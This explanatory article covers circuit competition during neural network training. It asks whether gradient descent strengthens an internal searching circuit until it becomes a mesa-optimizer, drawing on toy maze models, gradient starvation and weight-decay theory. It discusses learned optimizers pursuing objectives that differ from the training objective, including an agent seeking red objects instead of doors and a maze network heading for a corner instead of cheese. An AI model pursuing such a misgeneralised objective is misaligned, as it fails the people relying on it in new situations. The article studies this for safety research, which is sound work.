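# Competition between circuits during training, and whether gradient descent amplifies a circuit that optimizes

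## What it would mean for training to amplify an optimizing circuit

Circuit competition is the process by which training divides a neural network's output among internal mechanisms that can each help produce the right answer. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in the case where one of these mechanisms performs a search, meaning that it scores several options and passes the best one forward. Further training might strengthen the search until it determines nearly everything the network does, leave it working beside cruder rules of thumb, or replace it with them. Which of these happens matters most in situations that training never covered, because a search and a rule of thumb can agree on every training example and still give different answers on a new one.

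### Training and the parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a picture of a maze, and gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^−d), where *d* is the first logit minus the second. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%.

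The loss measures how wrong the network is. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A mechanism grows or shrinks as its parameters change, and gradient descent never compares whole mechanisms with one another.

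Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which usually takes larger parameters. Many training runs therefore add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that the two terms pull in opposite directions and must balance wherever training settles. They call a mechanism more efficient if it produces larger logits, and so more confident predictions, from the same parameter norm.

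The technical term for a mechanism inside a network is a circuit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of features (things the network detects) and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found units that respond to curves and traced how the network builds them from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer below, through positive weights that are themselves arranged in a curve. Later work applies the same idea to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The final state is the encoded input plus everything the components added, so it makes sense to ask how much of an answer came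 from one circuit.

Researchers answer that question by ablation. They replace the activity of some components with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. If ablating a circuit degrades the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it. The opposite test ablates everything except the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) calls a circuit *faithful* if it preserves the behaviour on its own. Few small circuits do well on both tests. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and they name redundant pathways as one reason why strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve.

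### A maze network with two ways of finding the exit

A network that is given a maze and has to turn left or right at each junction could learn two circuits through training. One traces several routes onward from the junction, checks which of them reach the exit and how long they are, and raises the logit of the turn that begins the best route. This is an optimizing circuit, or searching circuit, because it generates or refines candidate answers, scores them against a criterion and passes on the best one. The other circuit detects the direction of the exit and raises the logit of the turn that points that way. This is a heuristic circuit, because it maps a feature of the input directly to an answer without generating candidates.

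The network might also hold a memorising circuit, which recognises particular training mazes and stores the turns for each, but is useless on a new maze. A generalising circuit uses a method that also gives correct answers on inputs that were not in training. The path search generalises, at least in mazes small enough for it to trace. "Head towards the exit" generalises only partly, because it fails wherever the right route starts by leading away from the exit.

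We can assign each of the two circuits an invented number for how much it adds to the logit difference in favour of its preferred turn.

| Path search adds | Exit rule adds | Probability of the correct turn where both circuits favour it | Probability of the correct turn where only the search favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

If the training mazes contain only junctions where the two circuits agree, these three networks have exactly the same cross-entropy, because their sums are equal and the loss depends only on the sum. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set, compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. In such a case, something other than how well the finished network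 fits the data must decide the split between the circuits. Candidates are the order in which the circuits formed, how fast each one grows, and weight decay.

The top row shows a takeover, in which one circuit supplies nearly all of the output. That circuit can be a heuristic or a search. The middle row shows sharing, where several circuits supply the output together. Displacement happens over time, when a circuit that once dominated loses its share to another. This would happen if the network began training in the state shown in the top row and ended in the state shown in the bottom row.

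The middle row also shows how ablation can mislead. With either circuit removed, the other still gives the correct turn a probability of 88%, so the network still turns the right way. Someone who counted only correct turns would conclude that neither circuit mattered, even though each supplies half of the logits in favor of the correct turn.

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the worry about learned search its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching.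 They call gradient descent the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work in training. Nobody specifies it, and it can differ from the criterion the programmers used. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, since both goals work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to that object instead of a door.

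They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network and expressly reject the picture of a subagent inside it. An optimizing circuit is therefore something smaller. If a path search supplies a fortieth of a maze network's logit, the network contains an optimizing circuit, but it would be odd to call the network an optimizer for that reason. One way training could produce a mesa-optimizer is by amplifying such a circuit, that is, increasing its contribution to the output, until the search governs what the network does.

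Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that no line separates search from heuristics. Read literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition might even cover a transformer's attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweighs them. The post compares present networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably runs no tree search but relies on habits formed through years of explicit search. On this view, networks contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like steps among them, and more capable networks contain more such steps, with no cut-off at which optimization begins.

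One reader objected in the comments that transformers trained to infer a function from examples in the prompt perform much like a network fitted by thousands of steps of gradient descent, and that their estimates of the function seem to improve from layer to layer, which would be a fairly clean iterative procedure. This counts somewhat against the claim that networks will contain only messy mechanisms. It mostly doesn't affect the claim that search comes in degrees, since a circuit may look ahead by two squares or by twenty, and may weigh two routes or all of them. If search does come in degrees, it is harder to describe training as a competition between circuits. The exit rule might slowly acquire a step that checks for dead ends, and then another that compares two corridors, so that search grows in the network without a separate searching circuit ever beating a heuristic one.

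### Formation, strengthening and control

Whether training amplifies search is really several questions, and an argument that settles one of them is easily taken to settle the rest.

A searching circuit has to form before training can amplify it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as a question of reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it needs a path to the search along which performance rises more or less steadily, and they note that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a circuit that traces routes but cannot score them does not reduce the loss. Their best-known argument for mesa-optimizers, that a search is a compressed form of a complicated policy, gives a reason to expect training to prefer a search, but it does not show that such a path exists.

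Suppose that the circuit has formed and works a little. Whether further training strengthens it depends on how much each gradient step changes its parameters and those of rival circuits, and on how much weight decay shrinks both. A circuit can grow stronger without gaining control of the model's behavior. If the path search grows from 0.5 to 1 while the exit rule stays at 3, training has amplified the search, but the exit rule still determines the move at every junction where the two disagree. A circuit can also gain control without growing stronger, if its rival shrinks enough.

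*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) describes a network of 3.5 million parameters that had learned, by reinforcement learning, to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers tried to predict its choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, using three distances, including the straight-line distance between the cheese and the square where the paths divide. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Neither goal had complete control of the network, and which one prevailed depended partly on the maze.

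Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels steer the network, mostly through the information they carry about the cheese's position. This is good evidence for two competing goals in one network, but not for path search, because a channel that marks the cheese could feed either a search or a plain rule such as "go towards the mark". It also doesn't show whether training strengthened the channels, because the researchers examined only a finished network.

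### Why "two circuits" is a simplification

The mathematics of circuit competition usually starts from a sum. In the toy model of Varma and colleagues the logit for each answer is

*w*<sub>G</sub> × (output of the generalising circuit) + *w*<sub>M</sub> × (output of the memorising circuit)

and training adjusts the two weights. The circuits themselves are fixed lookup tables. Varma and colleagues are open about the gap between this and a real network, where both circuits are learned mechanisms, where circuits can interfere with one another, and where a realistic task draws on many families of circuits at once. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) likewise treats the independence of its two sub-circuits as a working assumption, and doubts that larger models on natural tasks allow a clean division between memorising and generalising.

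Real circuits share parts. Olah and colleagues describe a single InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so any circuit that uses this neuron shares parameters with unrelated circuits. In the imagined maze network, both the path search and the exit rule would presumably need information about where the walls are. If they use the same wall detectors, the search's contribution has no single value. A training step that sharpens the detectors for the sake of the exit rule also improves the search, and a researcher who ablates them disables both circuits and learns little about either.

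The boundary of a circuit also depends on researchers' choices. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit they find varies with how they define the network's graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness. Researchers can also miss part of the machinery behind a behavior. Mini and colleagues must have missed some of the cheese-seeking machinery in the maze study, because editing all 11 cheese channels redirected the network somewhat better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better than either.

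The two-circuit picture can still be useful for small networks on simple tasks, where the circuits can be distinct enough for researchers to handle separately. In one experiment in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), slowing the learning of the generalising circuit alone shifted the point at which generalising won out over memorising. The larger the network and the more complex the task, the more "the share of circuit A" depends on how it is measured.

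No known experiment follows a full optimizer as it competes with heuristics throughout training. The best-controlled experiments make a second substitution by setting a generalising circuit, rather than an optimizer, against a memorising one. They include studies of grokking, where a network jumps to good accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. A generalising circuit need not search. Keeping one hand on the wall, for example, gets a person out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, without comparing routes. Similarly, the networks that grok modular addition use a fixed trigonometric calculation.

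Some findings from these experiments should still apply to a circuit that searches, because gradient descent acts on any circuit through its effect on the loss and the size of its parameters. But a search needs several steps in sequence, and its parts may be useless until they work together. It also has its own criterion, which may differ from the training objective. A circuit for modular addition has no such criterion, so its growth during training cannot show which objective a searching circuit would have.

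## Theory: why the circuit that starts strongest grows fastest

The loss depends only on the sum of the circuits' contributions. If we treat the circuits as separate and ignore weight decay for now, we can therefore calculate how fast gradient descent strengthens the path search and the exit rule in the maze network. Each circuit's growth rate depends heavily on its strength when training begins, so a circuit that starts stronger can grow faster than one that is much more useful.

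### One error drives both circuits

Let *w*<sub>S</sub> and *w*<sub>H</sub> be the strengths of the search and the heuristic, and let *f*<sub>S</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> be the amounts that each would add to the logit difference at strength 1. On any training example, the logit difference in favour of the correct turn is

*d* = *w*<sub>S</sub> *f*<sub>S</sub> + *w*<sub>H</sub> *f*<sub>H</sub>

Each *f* is positive where its circuit favours the correct turn and negative where it favours the wrong one. If the network gives the correct turn a probability of *p*, the cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, and a small increase in *d* lowers it at the rate 1 − *p*, which is the residual error. By the chain rule, a small increase in *w*<sub>S</sub> lowers the loss at the rate (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>S</sub>, and one in *w*<sub>H</sub> at the rate (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>H</sub>. The push on each circuit, *r*, is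 the average of its rate over the training examples.

The factor 1 − *p* is the same for both circuits because it depends on the whole network's prediction. It is 0.5 when the network is guessing and 0.02 when the network is 98% confident in the correct turn. If the exit rule improves the predictions, the gradient on the search circuit shrinks too, even though the search itself has not changed.

This doesn't yet explain why a head start matters. If each strength were a single parameter, it would grow at the rate *r*. Two circuits with equal pushes that started at 0.1 and 0.001 would gain the same amount, so when the stronger one reached 1, the weaker one would be at 0.901.

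### Growth in proportion to strength

Real circuits usually run through several layers. One layer might detect the direction of the exit and the next might turn that into a logit. The circuit's strength is then the product of the two layers' strengths, *w* = *a* × *b*. A change in *a* is multiplied by *b* before it reaches the output, so the push on *a* is *r* × *b*. Likewise, the push on *b* is *r* × *a*. If the two factors are equal, *w* grows at the rate 2*rw*. As with compound interest, a circuit that is a hundred times stronger grows a hundred times faster.

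For *N* equal factors, each factor grows at *r* times the product of the others, which gives

d*w*/d*t* = *N* *r* *w*<sup>2 − 2/*N*</sup>

With *N* = 1, the single parameter grows at a steady rate, and with *N* = 2, growth is exponential. With *N* = 3, the exponent is 4/3, so growth is faster than exponential for as long as the push lasts.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived the two-factor case for deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes such networks as still a tractable model of how depth in particular affects learning. The 2013 paper used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so its residual is *s* − *ab*, where *s* measures how strongly an input pattern correlates with the output. It also showed that *a*² − *b*² stays constant during training.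 Two factors that start small therefore become nearly equal as they grow, so it is reasonable to assume they are equal.

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues derived the general law under cross-entropy for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The derivation requires strong assumptions. For their exact solution, each class consists of one example repeated many times, and no neuron responds to both classes at the start of training.

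As an example of how much a head start matters, suppose the exit rule starts at strength 0.1 and the path search at 0.001, with two factors each. The search gets twice the push, because it adds twice as much to the logit difference per unit of strength. The exit rule then grows by a factor of e<sup>2*rt*</sup> and the search by e<sup>4*rt*</sup>. When the exit rule has grown tenfold and reached 1, the search has grown a hundredfold but reached only 0.1. The search's growth factor remains the square of the exit rule's even if the pushes change, because both shrink together with the residual error.

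In principle, the search eventually catches up with the exit rule. If both circuits favour the correct turn on every example, their contributions become equal when each adds 5 to the logit difference. By then the residual error is below one in 20,000, and training has taken more than 250 times as long as the exit rule needed to reach strength 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the logit in their model eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time. In practice, a run would end long before the search caught up.

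Compounding also explains why a circuit can seem to appear suddenly. With two factors and a constant push, growing from 0.001 to 0.01 takes as long as growing from 0.1 to 1. But if the circuit is working alone, a logit difference of 0.01 raises the probability of the correct answer only from 50% to 50.25%, while a difference of 1 raises it to 73%. The loss therefore stays almost flat at first, then drops quickly, and flattens again as the residual error runs out. The circuit's contribution follows an S-curve over time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found similar curves when they trained a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. A searching circuit could become a hundred times stronger before it had any visible effect, so anyone who watched only the loss would miss most of its growth.

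### A search needs several parts at once

A searching circuit needs a generator, an evaluator and a selector, and we can treat its strength as the product of their strengths. The push on the evaluator is *r* times the generator's strength times the selector's strength, so the evaluator gets almost no gradient while the other two parts are weak. The table gives the time that a circuit with equal parts needs to reach strength 1 under a constant push.

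| Number of parts | Starting at strength 0.1 | Starting at strength 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9/*r* | 1.0/*r* |
| 2 | 1.2/*r* | 3.5/*r* |
| 3 | 1.2/*r* | 9.0/*r* |

A third part adds almost no time if the circuit starts at 0.1, but it makes the wait about 2.6 times as long if the circuit starts at 0.001. This comparison favours the three-part circuit, because its parts each start at 0.1 when the product is 0.001, while those of the two-part circuit start at about 0.03. If the parts of both circuits start at 0.1, the two-part circuit starts at 0.01 and needs only 2.3/*r*.

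The exit rule's lead over the search is therefore larger if the exit rule has two parts and the search has three. With the same starting strengths as before, and still with twice the push, the search is only at 0.0022 when the exit rule reaches 1. In the growth law, a third factor slows growth while the strength is below about 0.3 and speeds it up above that, so this result need not contradict the remark by Tachet des Combes and colleagues that deeper networks learn faster.

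These figures assume that the network has to build all three parts from nothing, but it might already have some of them. Suppose other circuits use the same generator and selector, so each already has a strength of 0.5, while the evaluator starts at 0.001. The product of the three strengths is only 0.00025, but the evaluator starts with a quarter of the full push, and the search reaches strength 1 after about 2.1/*r*. Three equal parts with the same product would take about 15/*r*. How soon a search can form may therefore depend more on which parts the network has already learned for other reasons than on the search's overall starting strength.

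A similar idea might explain how a language model develops the induction circuit, which lets it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The circuit uses two attention heads, the components that move information between words, and each lowers the loss only if the other is present. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests that a head that attends evenly to all earlier words might exist by chance and act as a poor substitute for one of the two, which would make the other slightly useful and give it a gradient. The post presents this as one plausible explanation among several.

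The product formula also assumes that every part starts with the correct sign. If the evaluator initially ranks bad routes above good ones, the search favours wrong turns. Gradient descent then corrects the evaluator, but it also weakens the generator and the selector, because they are contributing to mistakes at that point. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed the two-factor case, using a single ReLU neuron whose incoming weights detect the right inputs but whose outgoing weight has the wrong sign. If the detection is strong enough relative to the outgoing weight, that weight crosses zero and learning succeeds; otherwise, the neuron stops responding and never recovers. By the same logic, training could dismantle a partly formed search circuit before it became useful.

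### How a heuristic starves a search

So far, the pushes on the two circuits have shrunk together. In most tasks, though, a heuristic works on some examples and not on others, so the push on the search circuit depends on where the heuristic fails.

Suppose the exit rule now adds 3 to the logit difference at 90% of junctions and nothing at the other 10%. The search is still very weak but favours the correct turn everywhere, with an *f* of 1. Before either circuit had grown, the residual error was 0.5 at every junction, and so was the average push on the search. Now the residual error is 0.047 at the easy junctions and still 0.5 at the hard ones:

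0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.093

The push has fallen by more than 80%, and over half of what remains comes from the 10% of junctions that are hard. If the exit rule doubles its logit to 6, the push falls only slightly further, to 0.052, and nearly all of what remains comes from the hard junctions. The search keeps receiving this push until some circuit solves the hard junctions, which a memorising circuit could do just as well as the search.

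A real exit rule would favour the wrong turn at the hard junctions instead of staying silent. If it does so at 10% of junctions, as strongly as it favours the right turn elsewhere, those mistakes limit its growth. It stops growing at a logit of 2.2, where its small remaining gains at the easy junctions balance its large losses at the hard ones. The push on the search is then 0.18, almost twice as much as with the silent heuristic. A heuristic therefore reduces the push on rival circuits most if it makes few confident mistakes in training.

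Tachet des Combes and colleagues called this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction λ also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They proved that when training reaches the required confidence, the logit for the rare feature on its own is at most λ times the logit for the common one. If one example in ten contains the rare feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the network gives an example with only the rare feature a probability of at most 72%. The main proof assumes that the common feature starts at least 1/λ times as strong as the rare one, so some of the gap is present from the beginning, although an appendix relaxes some of the assumptions.

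They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, and trained a standard network to tell the animals apart. It classified modified test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unmodified ones right, which is worse than guessing. Starvation predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network never learned what cats look like, or learned a little that its response to brightness outweighed.

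*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines the effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, the stronger starves the weaker. The theorem covers a two-class network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, and it describes only the end point of training. It also assumes a linearised network, so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. Growth doesn't compound in such a network, so sharing the residual error is enough to cause starvation without compounding.

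They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network could fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, little error remains from which it could learn chess. This resembles competition between a search and a heuristic, though the chess skill in the example need not take the form of a search.

Their proposed remedy partly tests the mechanism. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the logits, which stops a strong feature from driving the residual error to zero. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. The penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. They argue that with the penalty, the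 network still learned colour but also the digit shapes. The test is imperfect because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which made colour a better guide than shape in training, and because the researchers used the test images to choose the size of the penalty.

### Races between neurons and between pathways

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, looked for compounding and starvation together in individual neurons. She defines a neuron's strength as the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. Early in training, this strength grows at a rate proportional to itself and to the neuron's alignment, the cosine of the angle between its incoming weights and the direction that would reduce the loss most. If two neurons share a target direction and have alignments of 0.9 and 0.6, the second will have grown a hundredfold by the time the first has grown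 a thousandfold. The well-aligned neurons then reduce the error, which slows the growth of the others that share their target.

Pinson tested the theory by training networks with a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons to separate small greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and cats from those of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small initial weights, strength rose exponentially with alignment just before the loss dropped, and alignment at that point predicted very well which neurons would end up strongest. The pattern was weaker with initial weights of a more usual size, and weaker still with 2,000 images, though early alignment still predicted final strength. She also expects some neurons to catch up late, because the target directions can shift once the easy part of the task is done, and a badly aligned neuron may then become well aligned.

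According to *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a small network on handwritten digits, deleted most of its weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. A network with 21.1% of the weights then learned faster than the original and reached a higher accuracy. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that large random networks contain small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can match the whole network when trained alone. They also make the stronger conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains these subnetworks. If that conjecture is true, gradient descent might amplify a crude searching circuit simply because it existed at the start.

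The evidence for the hypothesis doesn't support the conjecture. Later work found that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that deleting weights is itself a powerful form of optimization. A subnetwork may recognise dogs once the other weights are deleted, but its neurons don't respond to dogs inside the full network, so there is no reason to expect gradient descent to strengthen them for recognising dogs. Pinson's account avoids this objection, because the alignment that helps a neuron grow can be measured inside the full network. But although her account explains how a useful neuron grows, it doesn't show that a ready-made search circuit is ever among the candidates.

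*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzes whole pathways instead of neurons. It studies gated deep linear networks, in which switches turn connections on or off for each input. The switches let the network compute nonlinear functions while keeping the mathematics close to that of a linear network. The task is to translate from any of *M* input formats to any of *M* output formats. A network can solve it with a separate pathway for each of the *M*² combinations or by sending everything through one shared hidden layer.

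They proved that, under certain conditions, training such a network reduces to a small set of independent equations. In these equations, a pathway learns faster if more tasks run through it. With ten input formats and ten output formats, sharing the hidden layer among all 100 combinations multiplies its learning rate by 100 and that of the input and output layers by 10. They conclude that if pathways in one network are shared to different degrees, the most shared one will come to dominate. In their simulations, this happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and the network then also handled combinations it had never seen.

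The proof assumes squared error, a special starting state in which different patterns do not interfere, and switches that the researchers set in advance, so it doesn't explain how a network would learn the switches. The evidence that shared pathways dominate comes from the simulations and from comparing the learning speeds of separately analysed designs. If the result extends to real circuits, a search whose generator and evaluator serve many tasks would have an advantage over heuristics that each serve one. A heuristic that many tasks share would have the same advantage.

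The competition also depends on small initial weights. When Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen used large ones, the network still learned its training tasks but no longer formed a shared pathway, and it failed on new combinations. Each factor then changes little relative to its size, so growth is nearly additive, as in the single-parameter case, and barely compounds.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, found a different form of competition at standard initial sizes, where the network's output is substantial from the start. Their two-layer network learns a function that depends on only a few directions in its input. They track how much of the total squared size of the weights lies in different groups of directions or neurons. In simplified form, a favoured group *p* and a competing group *q* follow the equations

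d*p*/d*t* = *p* [*A*(1 − *p* − *Bq*) + κ(1 − *p*)]

d*q*/d*t* = *q* [*A*(1 − *p* − *Bq*)]

*A*, *B* and κ are positive constants. Weight decay, omitted here, speeds up the outcome. Both groups grow multiplicatively and share the term with *A*, but *p* also has a growth term of its own. When *B* = 1, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8, the shared term is zero but *p* still grows. That growth makes the shared term negative, so *q* shrinks. The favoured group therefore gains at the other's expense, whereas in a pure race the slower competitor would only stop growing.

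The difference comes partly from the loss. Zhou and colleagues use squared error, so the network can overshoot its target, and gradient descent then pushes weights back down. Under cross-entropy the residual error is 1 − *p*, which is never negative because *p* is a probability, so a circuit that favours the correct answer on every training example always gets a small upward push. Their proof also requires a slight change to gradient descent for a short period, but ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation with 100 input directions, 20 of them relevant to the task. Because the initial weights were random, about 80% of their total started in the irrelevant directions. Training moved most of it into the relevant ones despite this fourfold head start, because they had a push that the others lacked.

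## Theory: when one circuit takes over and when several share the output

Under cross-entropy alone, a circuit that favours the correct answer on every training example keeps getting stronger, so the split between two such circuits depends on how each grew during training. Weight decay can overturn that result because it shrinks every circuit, and a circuit keeps its strength only if the gradient offsets the shrinkage. The outcome then depends on how much parameter norm each circuit needs, and an early lead may matter a great deal or not at all.

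### A toy model with a cost for strength

In the toy model of Varma and colleagues, the generalising and the memorising circuit add the same amount to the logit of the correct answer on every training example. On test examples, the memorising circuit is confidently wrong. Each circuit has a number *P*, its parameter norm at strength 1, so a smaller *P* means a more efficient circuit. At strength *w* the norm is *w*<sup>1/κ</sup>*P*, and weight decay adds this to the loss for each circuit:

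(α/2) × (*w*<sup>1/κ</sup> *P*)²

The exponent κ describes how a circuit's output scales with its parameters, so that multiplying every parameter by *c* multiplies the output by *c*<sup>κ</sup>. In a ReLU network with no constant terms, κ is the number of layers. Doubling the output therefore requires parameters twice as large in a one-layer circuit but only 1.41 times as large in a two-layer circuit. A circuit that is a product of *N* equal factors, as in the growth law, has κ = *N*.

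Varma and colleagues ran three simulations with 113 possible answers and κ = 1.2. Each circuit's strength was the product of two numbers, whose starting values set the speed of learning. In the first simulation, the generalising circuit was twice as efficient (*P* = 1, against 2 for the memorising circuit) but started much more slowly. The memorising circuit quickly reduced the training loss. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising circuit. The test loss fell after this long delay, as in grokking, and the total parameter norm fell too.

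The second simulation raised the generalising circuit's *P* to 4, making it less efficient than the other circuit. The generalising circuit never grew, and the test loss stayed high. In the third, the generalising circuit was again twice as efficient, but both circuits learned at the same speed. The test loss fell with the training loss, without delay. In this model, efficiency determines which circuit ends up stronger, and the difference in speed produces the delay. Varma and colleagues use the simulations only to check that these ingredients are enough to cause grokking.

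### The split between circuits that agree

If two circuits of strengths *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> agree on every training example, moving a little strength from one to the other leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Where both circuits survive at the minimum, such a move must leave the penalty unchanged as well, so one more unit of strength must cost the same in either circuit. That cost is the derivative of the penalty:

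(α/κ) × *P*² × *w*<sup>2/κ − 1</sup>

Setting the two costs equal and solving for the ratio gives

*w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>2</sub> = (*P*<sub>2</sub>/*P*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2κ/(2 − κ)</sup>

for κ below 2. The table shows the split when circuit 1 is twice as efficient, so that *P*<sub>2</sub>/*P*<sub>1</sub> = 2.

| κ | Ratio of strengths | Share of the more efficient circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 | 80% |
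| 1.2 | 8 : 1 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 64 : 1 | 98% |
| 2 or more | everything to circuit 1 | 100% |

When κ is below 2, each further unit of strength in a circuit adds more to the penalty than the one before. The first units in the less efficient circuit then add less than the last units in the efficient one, so sharing the output minimises the penalty. When κ is 2, every unit within a circuit adds the same amount, so the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit produces the whole output. When κ is above 2, each further unit adds less than the one before, which favours putting all the strength in one circuit.

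Varma and colleagues prove the result for any number of circuits and for penalties on the *q*-th power of the parameters, not just the square. The strengths are proportional to *P*<sup>−*q*κ/(*q* − κ)</sup> if κ is below *q*, and only the most efficient circuit survives if κ is *q* or more. With *q* = 2, this agrees with the table.

It fits the second simulation less well. At κ = 1.2, the generalising circuit should end with a ninth of the total strength rather than none. It starts slowly, so the run may have been too short for it to reach that share. Even if it had, the memorising circuit would still have determined the output on the test examples.

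### Established circuits and late arrivals

The theorem gives the minimum of the total loss, but gradient descent may not reach it. When κ is above 2, the weight-decay penalty per unit of strength rises without limit as a circuit's strength approaches zero. Weight decay then shrinks a very weak circuit faster than the gradient strengthens it, however efficient the circuit would be at full strength.

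The formula for the split now gives a threshold. With κ = 3, the exponent is −6, so a newcomer twice as efficient as a settled rival must start with 1/64 of the rival's strength, or weight decay will eliminate it. With κ = 4, it needs 1/16, and for very large κ the requirement approaches 1/4. Above the threshold, the newcomer grows and eventually takes over. At κ = 2 there is no threshold. A more efficient newcomer takes over from any starting strength above zero, and the rival's head start affects only how long that takes.

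This affects the three-part search, which has κ = 3. If a heuristic has already reduced the residual error, a search that forms late gets only a weak gradient, and weight decay may eliminate it. The search has a better chance if it passes the threshold before the heuristic has settled, or if other circuits already maintain some of its parts.

The theorem also gives all circuits the same κ, but a three-part search would compete with simpler rules that have a different κ. Suppose that, at a logit difference of 1, the squared norm is 1.5 for the search and 1 for a two-part exit rule. At a logit difference of *w*, the squared norms are 1.5*w*<sup>2/3</sup> and *w*, so the rule has the smaller norm below about 3.4 and the search has the smaller norm above that. Weaker weight decay permits larger logits, so it could favour the search. If both circuits had the same κ, α would cancel out of the ratio,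 and the strength of weight decay would not affect which circuit wins.

We can't infer κ directly from a network's architecture. For circuits that agree on the training data, the theorem allows a mixture only when κ is below 2 or the efficiencies are exactly equal. Yet Varma and colleagues found mixtures of memorising and generalising circuits in some real transformers, where a circuit runs through several weight matrices.

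### How the amount of data changes the balance

A circuit's efficiency can depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs additional parameter norm to store the answer to each new example, while a generalising circuit already gives the correct answer and needs no change. Varma and colleagues infer that memorising is more efficient on very small datasets and generalising is more efficient on large ones, with a critical dataset size at which they are equally efficient.

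How sharply the network changes around that size depends on κ. Suppose that the memorising circuit's squared norm is proportional to the number of examples and matches that of the generalising circuit at 1,000 examples. The generalising circuit's share of the strength is then:

| Training examples | κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | undetermined |
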